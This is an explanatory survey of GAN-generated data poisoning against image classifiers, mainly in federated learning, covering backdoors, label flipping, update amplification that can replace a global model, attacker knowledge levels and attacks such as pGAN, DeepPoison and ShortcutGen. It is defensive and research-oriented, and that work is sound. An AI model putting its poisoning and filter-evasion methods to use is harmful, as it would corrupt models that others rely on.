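# GAN-generated data poisoning under non-IID data and without knowledge of the victim model

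## Background: data poisoning, federated learning and generative adversarial networks

In GAN-generated data poisoning, an attacker uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make harmful training samples for a machine learning model. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them produces realistic synthetic data. A model that learns from the harmful samples performs worse or makes a specific mistake that the attacker chose. Most of the research is on image classifiers, and most of it is set in federated learning, where many participants train one model together while each keeps its own data. Synthetic samples suit federated learning because no one else can inspect a participant's data, so fakes go in unchecked, and because an attacker often needs examples of things that only other participants have.

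### The aims of poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by adding or altering samples in its training data. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known attack was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks outside the laboratory are hard to mount because they require some control over training, but they do happen. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

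Some attackers poison data to make the model fail, which NIST calls availability poisoning. According to NIST, this usually shows up in the performance figures that operators already monitor. An attacker who only mislabels samples may also need to mislabel a large percentage of them.

A narrower aim is to make the model mistake one class for another without affecting the other classes. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) did this by label flipping in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. In one of their tests, every malicious participant relabelled its airplane images as birds and then trained normally, with no knowledge of the model's design. They call this targeted poisoning. NIST reserves that term for attacks on a small number of chosen inputs, so "targeted" in a paper's title may mean either kind of attack.

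The third aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour in which the model misclassifies inputs that carry a chosen trigger and handles other inputs normally. In the first such attack, BadNets in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The model learned to associate the patch with that class. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ease of this to the size of deep networks, which can memorise poisoned samples without losing much accuracy on clean ones.

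In model poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts a shared model by tampering directly with the parameter updates sent to the server (parameters are the numbers a model learns), and need not touch any data. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* that data and model poisoning overlap in practice, because training on poisoned data also produces a poisoned update. They describe one GAN attack in which a participant behaves honestly at first, trains a GAN to imitate other participants' data, makes poisoned samples from the imitations and then sends a scaled-up update. Both the samples and the scaling contribute to the attack's success, and a single success rate cannot separate their effects.

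### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard averaging rule, FedAvg. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the participants, or clients, and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data and returns the result. The server then averages what comes back, giving more weight to clients with more examples:

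$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ denotes the parameters that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients being averaged. The result becomes the global model for the next round.

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, hold 500, 300 and 200 examples, and one parameter of the shared model starts the round at 1.0. The attacker controls client C.

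| Client | Weight | Value returned, all honest | Value returned, C trains on poison | Value returned, C also amplifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 examples) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B (300 examples) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C (200 examples) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| New global value | | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

With poisoned data alone, C lowers the average from 1.17 to 0.97. This cancels the progress A and B made, but the average is still far from the 0.2 that C's own training produced. The last column adds an amplification factor, the number by which an attacker multiplies its update before sending it. C's update is the change from 1.0 to 0.2, or −0.8. Multiplying it by five gives −4.0, so C returns 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0.

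The factor of five comes from C's weight (1,000 / 200 = 5) and exactly undoes the averaging. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues derive the general case for equally weighted clients. With $n$ clients in the round and a server learning rate $\eta$, an attacker who multiplies its update by $n/\eta$ replaces the global model with its own, provided the honest updates are close to zero because training has nearly converged. In the table, A and B are still moving the parameter, so the result is 0.33 instead of 0.2. The attacker also has to know how many clients take part, and most experiments make the generous assumption that it does.

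A training round may include no malicious clients. Tolpegin and colleagues used 50 clients, and the server selected five per round. At their default malicious share of 10%, the attacker controls five of the 50 clients, so counting the possible selections shows that about 58% of rounds would include none of them. Honest updates in those rounds then undo some of the poisoning. Their model could still converge accurately when the poisoning stopped early, and NIST reports that most federated backdoors fade unless the compromised clients keep taking part.

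### When clients hold different data

The averaging formula is the same whether the three clients above hold similar images or completely different ones. If the data is IID (independent and identically distributed), each client's dataset is a small random sample of the whole. If it is non-IID, the clients' datasets do not come from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues explain that with IID data, a client's own loss, the quantity that training reduces, equals the overall loss in expectation, while with non-IID data it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation. They expected non-IID data in practice because the data on a phone reflects one person's use of it.

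They tested it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had only two digits. This is label skew, the form of non-IID data in which each client holds only some classes, or holds them in unequal proportions. With the same training settings, the model needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID split and 229 on the skewed one. Most splits in the literature are milder, and some studies grade them with a heterogeneity index.

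The skew changes which attacks a poisoner can carry out. Suppose client A holds the digits 0 to 3, B holds 4 to 6, and C, the attacker, holds 7 to 9. C wants the global model to classify 2s as 7s. On an IID split, C's 200 images would include about twenty 2s that it could relabel as 7s, but under the skew it has none. It could label its own 7s as 2s, but that would teach the model to classify 7s as 2s. Tolpegin and colleagues ran their experiments on IID data, where malicious clients had images of the source class to relabel, so their results do not carry over to an attacker in C's position. A backdoor is easier because C can add a trigger to the images it does have, though the model must then respond to the trigger on digits that C never supplied.

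### Generative adversarial networks

If C cannot obtain 2s, perhaps it can make them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the GAN in 2014, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs the probability that it is real. The two play a game over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

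Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$, which means high probabilities for real samples and low ones for generated samples. It adjusts the generator to lower $V$, and the generator appears only in the second term, so the way to lower it is to produce samples that the discriminator scores as real. For a fixed generator the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

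where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. An image three times as likely under the real data as under the generator should score 0.75. At the ideal end of the game the two distributions coincide, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and $V$ equals $-\log 4$.

GAN training is not guaranteed to converge with real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence for updates made directly to the distributions, whereas real training updates the parameters of neural networks. The position has changed little since then. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the game as nonconvex in one set of parameters and nonconcave in the other, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold, and the usual training methods are practical numerical ones.

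The generator never receives a real sample and learns about the data only from gradients passed through the discriminator. This matters for poisoning because the generator can, in principle, learn about images its owner has never seen, if a network that has learned from those images serves as the discriminator.

A perfectly trained GAN would produce ordinary data, which would not harm a model if correctly labelled. The attacker has to add the harm by attaching a wrong label or a trigger, or by changing the GAN's objective. Zhao and colleagues describe pGAN, which changes the objective. It adds a classifier as a third network and trains the generator to mislead the classifier while still passing the discriminator.

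The original GAN also gives no control over which class comes out. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fixed this by feeding a label $y$ to both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z|y)))]$$

The discriminator now judges whether a sample is a plausible member of class $y$. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains that after training, the user picks a label and gets a new sample of that class. Mirza and Osindero generated MNIST digits this way as a proof of concept. Their model scored worse than the unconditional GAN on an estimate of how well it fitted held-out digits (132 against 225, higher being better), but for an attacker who wants 2s in particular, choosing the class matters more than the score. However, the label works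 only for classes the conditional GAN has trained on. If C trains one on its own 7s, 8s and 9s, it cannot use the label to get a 2.

GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different noise inputs to the same output. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the images in a batch share colours or textures, or show the same dog from several angles. Sometimes the generator produces one kind of sample until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switches to another kind, and repeats this cycle without covering the full range of the data. If an attacker used a partly collapsed generator to make a hundred images of the digit 2, the result might be small variations on a few images. These would cover little of the class, and the repetition would probably make the poison easier to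 detect.

### Measuring success

Papers on these attacks report several measures that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted test inputs that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Main task accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on clean test inputs. The accuracy drop is the difference, in percentage points, between main task accuracy and the accuracy of a model trained the same way without the poison.

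A hypothetical ten-class model classifies 90% of 10,000 clean images correctly. After a backdoor attack, it classifies 8,950 correctly and assigns the attacker's class to 950 of 1,000 images with the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is 95%, and accuracy drops by half a percentage point. If a different attack reduced the same model to random guessing, its accuracy would drop by 80 points to 10%, but the ASR would be only about 10%, because one guess in ten would match the attacker's class.

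Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled dog images as cats on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with IID data and 40% of participants malicious. Overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, which an operator might put down to a bad training run. Recall for dogs, the share of dog images classified correctly, fell from about 69% to zero. Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so this alone should have lowered overall accuracy by nearly seven points. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the other classes must have made up about three. Most of that gain presumably came from cats, since a model that labels more images as cats will get more of the cats right.

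Lost recall differs from ASR because a dog misclassified as a horse lowers recall without raising ASR. Some of the misclassifications that ASR counts would also happen without an attack. The unpoisoned model in those experiments already classified 200 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes as birds, so an ASR of 25% would be a strong result for airplanes but a weak one for dogs.

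The accuracy drop needs to be measured against a clean model trained on the same skewed data, because label skew slows training by itself, as the 229 rounds on MNIST showed. Comparing a poisoned model on skewed data with a clean model on IID data attributes to the attack damage that the skew caused.

### What the attacker lacks

An attacker in client C's position lacks data that others hold, and a GAN trained only on the attacker's own images will not supply it. The attacker may also lack access to the victim model. Access ranges from full knowledge of the architecture and parameters to none, and Zhao and colleagues observe that generative attacks typically require knowledge of the target model. Without it, the attacker must train the generator against a substitute, and the resulting poison may not work on the victim model.

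In ordinary federated learning, an attacker who participates as a client can see the victim model, because the server sends the global model to every participating client. That model has learned from all the clients' data, so it is also the attacker's best source of information about classes missing from its own data. Without access to the global model, an attacker who has no images of the digit 2 has no obvious way to learn what other clients' 2s look like, and can test the poison only on a substitute model.

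## What an attacker may know about the victim model

Papers on poisoning usually describe an attacker's access in a word, such as white-box or black-box. That word covers several kinds of information, and an attacker can have some without the others. Client C, who holds only the digits 7 to 9, may know every parameter of the global model and nothing about how the server combines updates. For GAN poisoning, the information that matters is:

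- The architecture, meaning the model's layers and how they connect.
- The current parameters. An attacker who lacks these may still be able to feed the model inputs and see its outputs.
- The training procedure, such as the loss function and the number of passes over the data.
- The aggregation rule, by which the server combines updates, and any defences that discard suspicious ones.
- The other participants' data.
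- The labels on the attacker's own data. Someone who takes over a device may find images on it without labels.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and current parameters, so it can compute the model's outputs and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither the architecture nor the parameters. A limited-knowledge (or grey-box) attacker lacks the current parameters but knows something, such as the architecture, that helps it imitate the model with a surrogate. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies models that keep adapting after deployment. Its grey-box attacker sees neither the parameters nor other users' samples, and uses a surrogate that approximates the victim's behaviour. These terms don't specify what the attacker knows about the aggregation rule, other participants' data or its own labels.

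An attacker described as "black-box" may or may not be able to see the model's outputs. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), a black-box attacker can obtain the model's output for any input. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) uses "nobox" for an attacker who cannot see even the outputs. A poisoner who can see outputs can train a surrogate model to copy them, and can check afterwards whether the poison worked.

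### An outsider who plants samples

An attacker may upload doctored images to a website from which a company will later collect training data. The victim model may not exist yet, so it may have no parameters to know, and the company may not have chosen an architecture. The attacker knows its own images but may not know what labels the company will give them. This is a black-box attack in the strong sense, at least for the first version of the model. If the company regularly retrains a public model, the attacker can query the current version and hope that the next one resembles it.

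pGAN, the three-network design in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019), trains a generator to mislead a classifier. It assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data, features, loss function and type of model, and controls the labels of the poison. This lets the attacker train its own copy of the victim. The researchers call the assumption unrealistic in most practical scenarios and use it to study the worst case. For a black-box attack, they suggest a surrogate classifier that only has to be "somewhat similar" to the real one.

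### A client who receives the model

A federated client receives the global model and normally runs the training procedure on its own device. For this reason, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes access in federated learning as generally not black-box. Client C has white-box access even though it never sees another participant's images.

Some federated learning papers treat access to the global model as the least an attacker could have. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), the attacker has "minimal" knowledge and controls only fake clients, which could be phones simulated on a laptop. It has no information from genuine clients, but the server still sends it the global model.

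How often the attacker sees the model depends on the size of the system. If a server picks 50 phones per round from a very large population and the attacker controls 0.01% of them, the attacker's phones receive the model in about one round in 200. Between those rounds, the attacker has only an old copy, which the 2019 survey calls "stale whitebox" access. This problem is not visible in experiments with few clients. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used 20 clients, and the server sampled ten per round. At the default malicious share of 40%, at least one malicious client takes part in all but about one round in 2,800. An old copy is probably almost as good as a new one for learning what a 2 looks like, but it is less useful for replacing the global model with an amplified update, because the size of that update depends on the current parameters.

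An attacker may also control a client's data without controlling the client. Someone who types misleading text into a phone keyboard poisons the phone's training data but cannot read the model out of the app's memory. Querying the keyboard does not help, because the model that makes predictions on the phone is separate from the one in training, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out. They consider this nobox position the realistic one for data poisoning on phones. To see the model in training, the attacker has to break into the device. Because this costs more, they estimate that such an attacker could control at most about 0.01% of clients, compared with 0.1% for one who only feeds in data.

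Their results roughly indicate how much an attacker gains by breaking in. On CIFAR-10, with non-IID data and plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%, more than twice the drop with a tenth as many clients. The attacks did not use a GAN, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the model poisoners could also send arbitrary updates. Despite its name, the nobox attacker knew the server's aggregation rule and, in some of the tests, the architecture.

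### Whether the attacker knows the defences

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that a client knows the aggregation rule. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) gives the attacker the model's parameters, architecture and outputs but not the rule, and excludes as impractical any attack that needs it. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows the rule and any defences. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. That is the right assumption for testing a defence, because these details can leak. It is less suitable for estimating how often an attack would succeed against a server that keeps its rule private.

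*Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much a server gains by keeping its aggregation rule secret. Suppose a server has two rules, and an attack tailored to either one lowers accuracy by 10 points if the server uses that rule and by 2 if it uses the other. An attacker who knows the rule can always lower accuracy by 10 points. If the server secretly picks a rule at random each round, either attack lowers accuracy by 6 points on average. In the paper's terms, secrecy and randomness reduce the damage from a maximum to an expectation. A fixed secret rule gives weaker protection, because the attacker can try each attack in turn and see which does the most harm. The "black box" in the title is the server's rule, but the selected clients still receive the up-to-date global model.

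### What each attack needs

An attack often uses less information than the attacker has. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, train the generator of their attack, VagueGAN, on one client's own data before federated training starts. That client later receives the global model every round, but the generator never uses it, so making the poison requires no access to the victim model. To choose good settings, however, Sun and colleagues measured the loss of global accuracy and the distance between honest and poisoned models. An attacker without the honest clients' models could measure that distance only in its own simulation.

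PoisonGAN and PI-SBA both use the global model as a discriminator to guide a generator towards data the attacker does not hold. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) limits the PI-SBA attacker's knowledge to its own images of some classes and the parameters it receives each round.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, generate poison with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. A diffusion model makes images by removing noise step by step. They call the attack black-box, meaning that malicious clients can change only their datasets and not the training process. This restricts the attacker's actions but not its knowledge of the model, and in their system the server sends the global model to every client.

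| Attack | Needs from the victim model | Needs in data | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| pGAN | Type of model and loss function, or a surrogate | The victim's training data | Attacker controls the poison's labels |
| PoisonGAN | Global parameters | Nothing from other clients | Attacker amplifies its updates |
| PI-SBA | Global parameters each round | Its own images of some classes | Attacker amplifies its updates |
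| VagueGAN | Nothing | Its own data (one variant works without labels) | None about the server's defences |
| PoiCGAN | Nothing to make the poison | A few of its own images, including the class to be misclassified | Attacker knows the aggregation rule and defences |
| PCDM | Nothing to make the poison | Its own data | Attacker cannot change local training |
| Graph autoencoder attack | Global parameters and other clients' local models | None | Attacker can intercept other clients' updates |

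pGAN is the only attack in the table that needs data belonging to others, and the only one designed outside federated learning. Outside federated learning, an attacker has no global model to learn from. VagueGAN, PoiCGAN and PCDM come closest to black-box attacks in how they make their poison, but their experiments make the attacker a client in a federated system. The results do not show how the poison would perform if an outsider planted it in someone else's dataset.

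### An attack that needs models and no data

The graph autoencoder attack in the last row has the opposite requirements to VagueGAN. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) considers a malicious device on a wireless network that has no training data but can overhear the models that honest devices upload. The attack is a form of model poisoning and doesn't use a GAN.

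Say the attacker overhears five honest models. It measures how similar each pair is, using the cosine of the angle between their parameter vectors, and treats the result as a graph whose points are devices and whose links are similarities. It then separates the models into this pattern of similarity and the remaining features, which reflect the devices' real data. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and rebuilds it, produces an altered pattern. The attacker combines the altered pattern with the genuine features to get a new set of models, and sends one of them to the server as its own. It trains the autoencoder towards this goal:

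$$\max_{\omega^a} F(\omega_g^a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\omega^a, \omega_g^a) \le d_T$$

Here $\omega^a$ is the malicious model, $\omega_g^a$ is the global model after the server has averaged it in, $F$ is the global training loss and $d$ is the distance between the two models. The attacker wants to maximize the loss while keeping its model within a distance $d_T$ of the global one, so that the server does not reject it as an outlier. The loss is a sum over the devices' training data, which the attacker does not have, and the published algorithm does not specify how the attacker estimates it.

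Li and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines, which are much simpler than deep networks. They did not specify how they divided the images among devices. With 15 honest devices and at least two attackers, average accuracy fell by about 20% on MNIST, 37% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and 12% on CIFAR-10. In a test with five devices, the malicious model was closer to the global model than the honest ones were, so a server that looks for distant models would miss it.

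Li and colleagues also varied how many honest devices the attacker overheard. As the number rose from 3 to 25, average accuracy fell by a further 13.6%, 11.2% and 16.4% on the three datasets. An ordinary client does not see other clients' models, because the server sends it only the average of their updates, and encryption should keep the individual updates private in transit. Li and colleagues reply that attackers have sometimes managed to decipher encrypted traffic. Even so, overhearing other devices is a much stronger requirement than joining as a client.

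The usual labels are also a poor guide to what an attacker has access to. *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to this attack as white-box, even though it uses no training data. PCDM is called "black-box", but its attacker holds the global model.

### Hiding the global model from clients

The server could keep attackers from learning from the global model by hiding it from them, but clients have to train that model. The server would need to let clients compute with a model they cannot read, or contribute without having it.

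A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the device cannot read, can hide a model from the client training it. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) puts selected layers of the model in such an area on the client's device. This is meant to stop malicious clients from extracting private data, but it would also hide those layers from a poisoner. Protecting only some layers greatly reduces the overhead but leaves the others visible. Some systems in the survey *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) run the client's entire training process inside the protected area to prevent tampering, which should also stop a client from amplifying its update. These systems exclude participants without suitable hardware, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists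 a reliably exploit-proof environment as an open challenge. Participants would also have to trust code they cannot inspect to handle their private data.

Encryption, as federated systems normally use it, does not hide the global model from a malicious client. In *BlindFL* (2025), clients encrypt their updates so that the server can combine them without reading them, but every client then receives the same decrypted global model. Keeping the model encrypted during local training too would require far more computation.

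The server could instead send each client only part of the model. The 2019 survey discusses this as a way to save bandwidth when, for example, a client's data contains only a few words from a language model's vocabulary. However, the choice of part can reveal something about the client's data to the server. Image classifiers are also harder to divide this way, because all classes share most of the layers. Clients could also exchange predictions on a public dataset instead of parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that such methods lose a lot of accuracy when there are many clients with non-IID data, which is the setting where an attacker most needs the global model.

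Hiding the model would also be only temporary if clients eventually get a finished copy, because an attacker could study that copy and then join the next training run.

The benefit would depend on the attack. PoisonGAN and PI-SBA would lose their discriminator, and client C would lose its source of information about 2s. VagueGAN could continue unchanged because it makes its poison from local data, and a protected processor would train on the fake images as it does on real ones.

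## Poison generators trained against a stand-in model

An outsider who plants images in a company's central training set has to make them without access to the victim model. If the generator needs a classifier to train against, the outsider must use a surrogate.

### Two nested problems

The attacker wants poison that makes the victim perform badly on clean data after training. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, define this as a two-level optimisation problem. Adapted to an attacker who adds a set of samples $P$ to the training data, it is

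$$\max_{P}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{clean}};\, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{train}} \cup P;\, \theta)$$

At the inner level, the victim picks the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise its loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the poisoned training set. At the outer level, the attacker picks $P$ to maximise the trained model's loss on clean data. This is hard because $\theta^*$ changes whenever $P$ does. If the victim takes an hour to train, the attacker needs an hour to see the effect of changing one pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them.

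A gradient would show the attacker how to change all the values at once, but it has to account for the victim's whole training run. Early attacks derived it from conditions that hold when training has finished. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), that calculation is too complex for neural networks. The paper's method instead computes the gradient by reversing the training procedure, which works for neural networks but is still slow. Muñoz-González, the paper's first author, later judged that it required too much computation to run as a comparison for pGAN.

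Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, reduced the computation this problem requires in two ways. They cut the inner level to a single training step, in which the target model updates once on a poisoned image and the attacker measures how much the model's loss on clean images rises. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to generate the poisoned image. This generator learns from the target model's gradients and from a reward for raising the loss, and it needs only one update of the target model per round. Their baseline, the direct gradient method, changes each pixel value slightly and measures the effect on the loss, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the image.

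With 1,000 clean images used to measure the damage, the generator made one poisoned CIFAR-10 image in 14.4 seconds, 239 times faster than the comparison method, which took 3,448 seconds. With ten clean images, the generator was 21 times faster on CIFAR-10, but the two methods took about the same time on MNIST. Both methods lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.2% to about 21%. On MNIST, the generator did less damage, leaving accuracy at 16.6%, compared with 8.8% for the other method.

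These figures overstate the generator's advantage, because computing a gradient by measuring one pixel value at a time is very slow. The attacker also knew the target's structure and exact weights. The target model learned from one poisoned image after another, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how poison would work when mixed into a large clean dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on a larger scale could weaken the attack.

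Yang and colleagues call the target model a discriminator, but no part of their design checks whether the images look real. The poisoned images raised the target's loss much more than normal images did, so the researchers proposed using this difference to detect them.

### pGAN's trade between damage and realism

pGAN adds the missing check, because its generator has to pass a discriminator as well as mislead the classifier. Every poisoned sample carries a label $y_p$ that the attacker has chosen, such as 5, and the discriminator compares it with real images of that class. The full objective is

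$$\min_G \max_{D,\,C}\; \alpha\, V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\, W(C,G)$$

where $V$ is the conditional GAN's objective for the class $y_p$, and

$$W(C,G) = -\Big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}_C(G(z|y_p))\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_C(x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ is the share of poison in its training data. The classifier is trained to raise $W$ by fitting all of its training data, including the poison. The generator is trained to lower $W$ by making samples that the classifier cannot easily fit to the label $y_p$.

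This turns the two nested problems into one game in which the networks take turns to update. However, the generator now serves the attacker's real goal only indirectly. It raises the classifier's loss on the poison, and a classifier trained on such samples is expected to do worse on clean images too.

The weight $\alpha$ balances damage against realism. At $\alpha = 1$, pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN that makes harmless samples, because the classifier has no influence. The discriminator has no influence at $\alpha = 0$, and the poison may be easy to spot. Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated this with two overlapping classes of points. As they lowered $\alpha$, the poison moved from the middle of its own class towards the overlap. At $\alpha = 0$ it landed far from the overlap, where a filter could detect it.

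They then tested pGAN against classifiers that separated 3s from 5s in MNIST and sneakers from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST. The defender filtered out unusual images before training. At $\alpha = 0.1$, replacing 40% of the MNIST training set with fake 5s raised the test error from 2.5% to more than 12%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error started at 4.75% and rose by less. The filters discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images, so the realism term worked as intended. But 40% is a very large share. Because the two classes were the same size and all the poison went into one of them, four out of five images labelled 5 were fake.

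A narrower attack needed less poison. With all ten digits and 10,000 training images, 4% poison raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1% (the ASR), while the overall error rose only slightly. That 4% is still 400 fake 5s, compared with only about 900 real 5s in a random sample of 10,000 MNIST images. In the two-class test, the damage shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images with the poison held at 20%.

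pGAN did more damage than label flipping in these experiments, but the comparison was with a restricted kind of flipping. To get past the filter, Muñoz-González and colleagues relabelled only the images that were closest to the other class. They expected plain label flipping to do more damage than pGAN against a victim with no filter. The advantage of pGAN is therefore that it evades detection, and that it gives the attacker more control. It raised only one kind of error, while label flipping raised errors in both directions.

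The experiments barely test transfer. In the two-class tests, the victim had the same layers, loss function and optimiser as the surrogate, and differed only in its starting weights and its sample of training images. In the ten-digit test, the surrogate was trained only on 3s and 5s, but its hidden layers were the same size as the victim's. For attacks on an unknown model, Muñoz-González and colleagues rely on the finding in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-Gradient Optimization* that poison can transfer between learning algorithms, but they did not test this for pGAN's poison.

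### DeepPoison

*DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses another three-network GAN and reports a much higher ASR, up to 91.74% with 7% poisoned samples on two collections of face photographs, LFW and CASIA. Its generator makes small changes to images of one class so that they carry hidden features of a second class. On MNIST, it gives 4s some of the features of 9s. The victim model learns to associate those features with the wrong label, and can then misclassify ordinary test images that have no visible trigger.

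This attacker knew a great deal about the victim. The generator learned from a feature extractor, which in the face experiments was FaceNet, the same network the victim used. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker trained the extractor on the complete dataset. Chen and colleagues did not test a victim with a different architecture, so the 91.74% is not a black-box result.

DeepPoison's ASR is also hard to compare with others, because the paper divides the number of successful attacks by the number of clean images the model classifies correctly. The paper misreads its significance test by taking p-values above 0.05 as evidence that DeepPoison beats its rivals, when a high p-value only means that the data do not rule out the opposite.

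### An untrained stand-in

ShortcutGen uses a surrogate that has learned nothing at all. van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, designed it for people who want to stop others from training on their photographs. Later papers call images treated this way "unlearnable examples". The purpose is protective, but the method is availability poisoning. The generator $G_\psi$ adds a barely visible perturbation to every training image $x$ and leaves the correct label $y$ in place:

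$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\text{init}}(x + G_\psi(x)),\, y\big)$$

pGAN's generator raises the classifier's loss, whereas this one lowers it. The perturbation makes the label so easy to predict that a network learns to recognise the perturbation instead of what a cat or a truck looks like. On clean test images the perturbation is absent, and the network has little to go on.

The discriminator $F_{\text{init}}$ is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with random weights that stay fixed while the generator trains. When a well-trained discriminator was used instead, the poison lowered accuracy by only 2%. Van Vlijmen and colleagues suggest that a trained network leads the generator towards features that help to classify images, while a random one leads it towards arbitrary shortcuts. A random network also resembles the victim at the start of its training. Because the discriminator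 never changes, the generator trained in two to two and a half hours. DeepConfuse, an earlier method that updates both networks in turn, took ten days on the same hardware.

A ResNet-18 victim trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.1% accuracy. On ShortcutGen's poison it ended at 10.5%, about the level of random guessing, but it had reached 61% after four passes through the data. A victim who stopped early could therefore have kept a partly useful model. A second version varied the images during the generator's training, as victims often do in theirs. This lowered the peak to 39% but left a final accuracy of 36%. Combining the two versions gave the lowest final accuracy, and this combination also transferred to other architectures:

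| Victim | Accuracy after clean training | Final accuracy on poison | Peak accuracy on poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (same as surrogate) | 94.1% | 6.4% | 41.0% |
| VGG11 | 91.4% | 9.9% | 30.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.4% | 11.0% | 43.2% |
| WideResNet | 95.6% | 5.9% | 38.3% |

The final accuracies are strong evidence that the poison transfers between architectures, but it transferred much less well to other data. When van Vlijmen and colleagues used the generator trained on CIFAR-10 to poison other datasets, the combined version lowered final accuracy only from 100% to 86.6% on MNIST and from 89.6% to 85.4% on photographs from ImageNet. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, found this weakness in most such methods. To reduce it, they trained their generator to tie each perturbation more directly to a class label, so that it relies less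 on what the images show.

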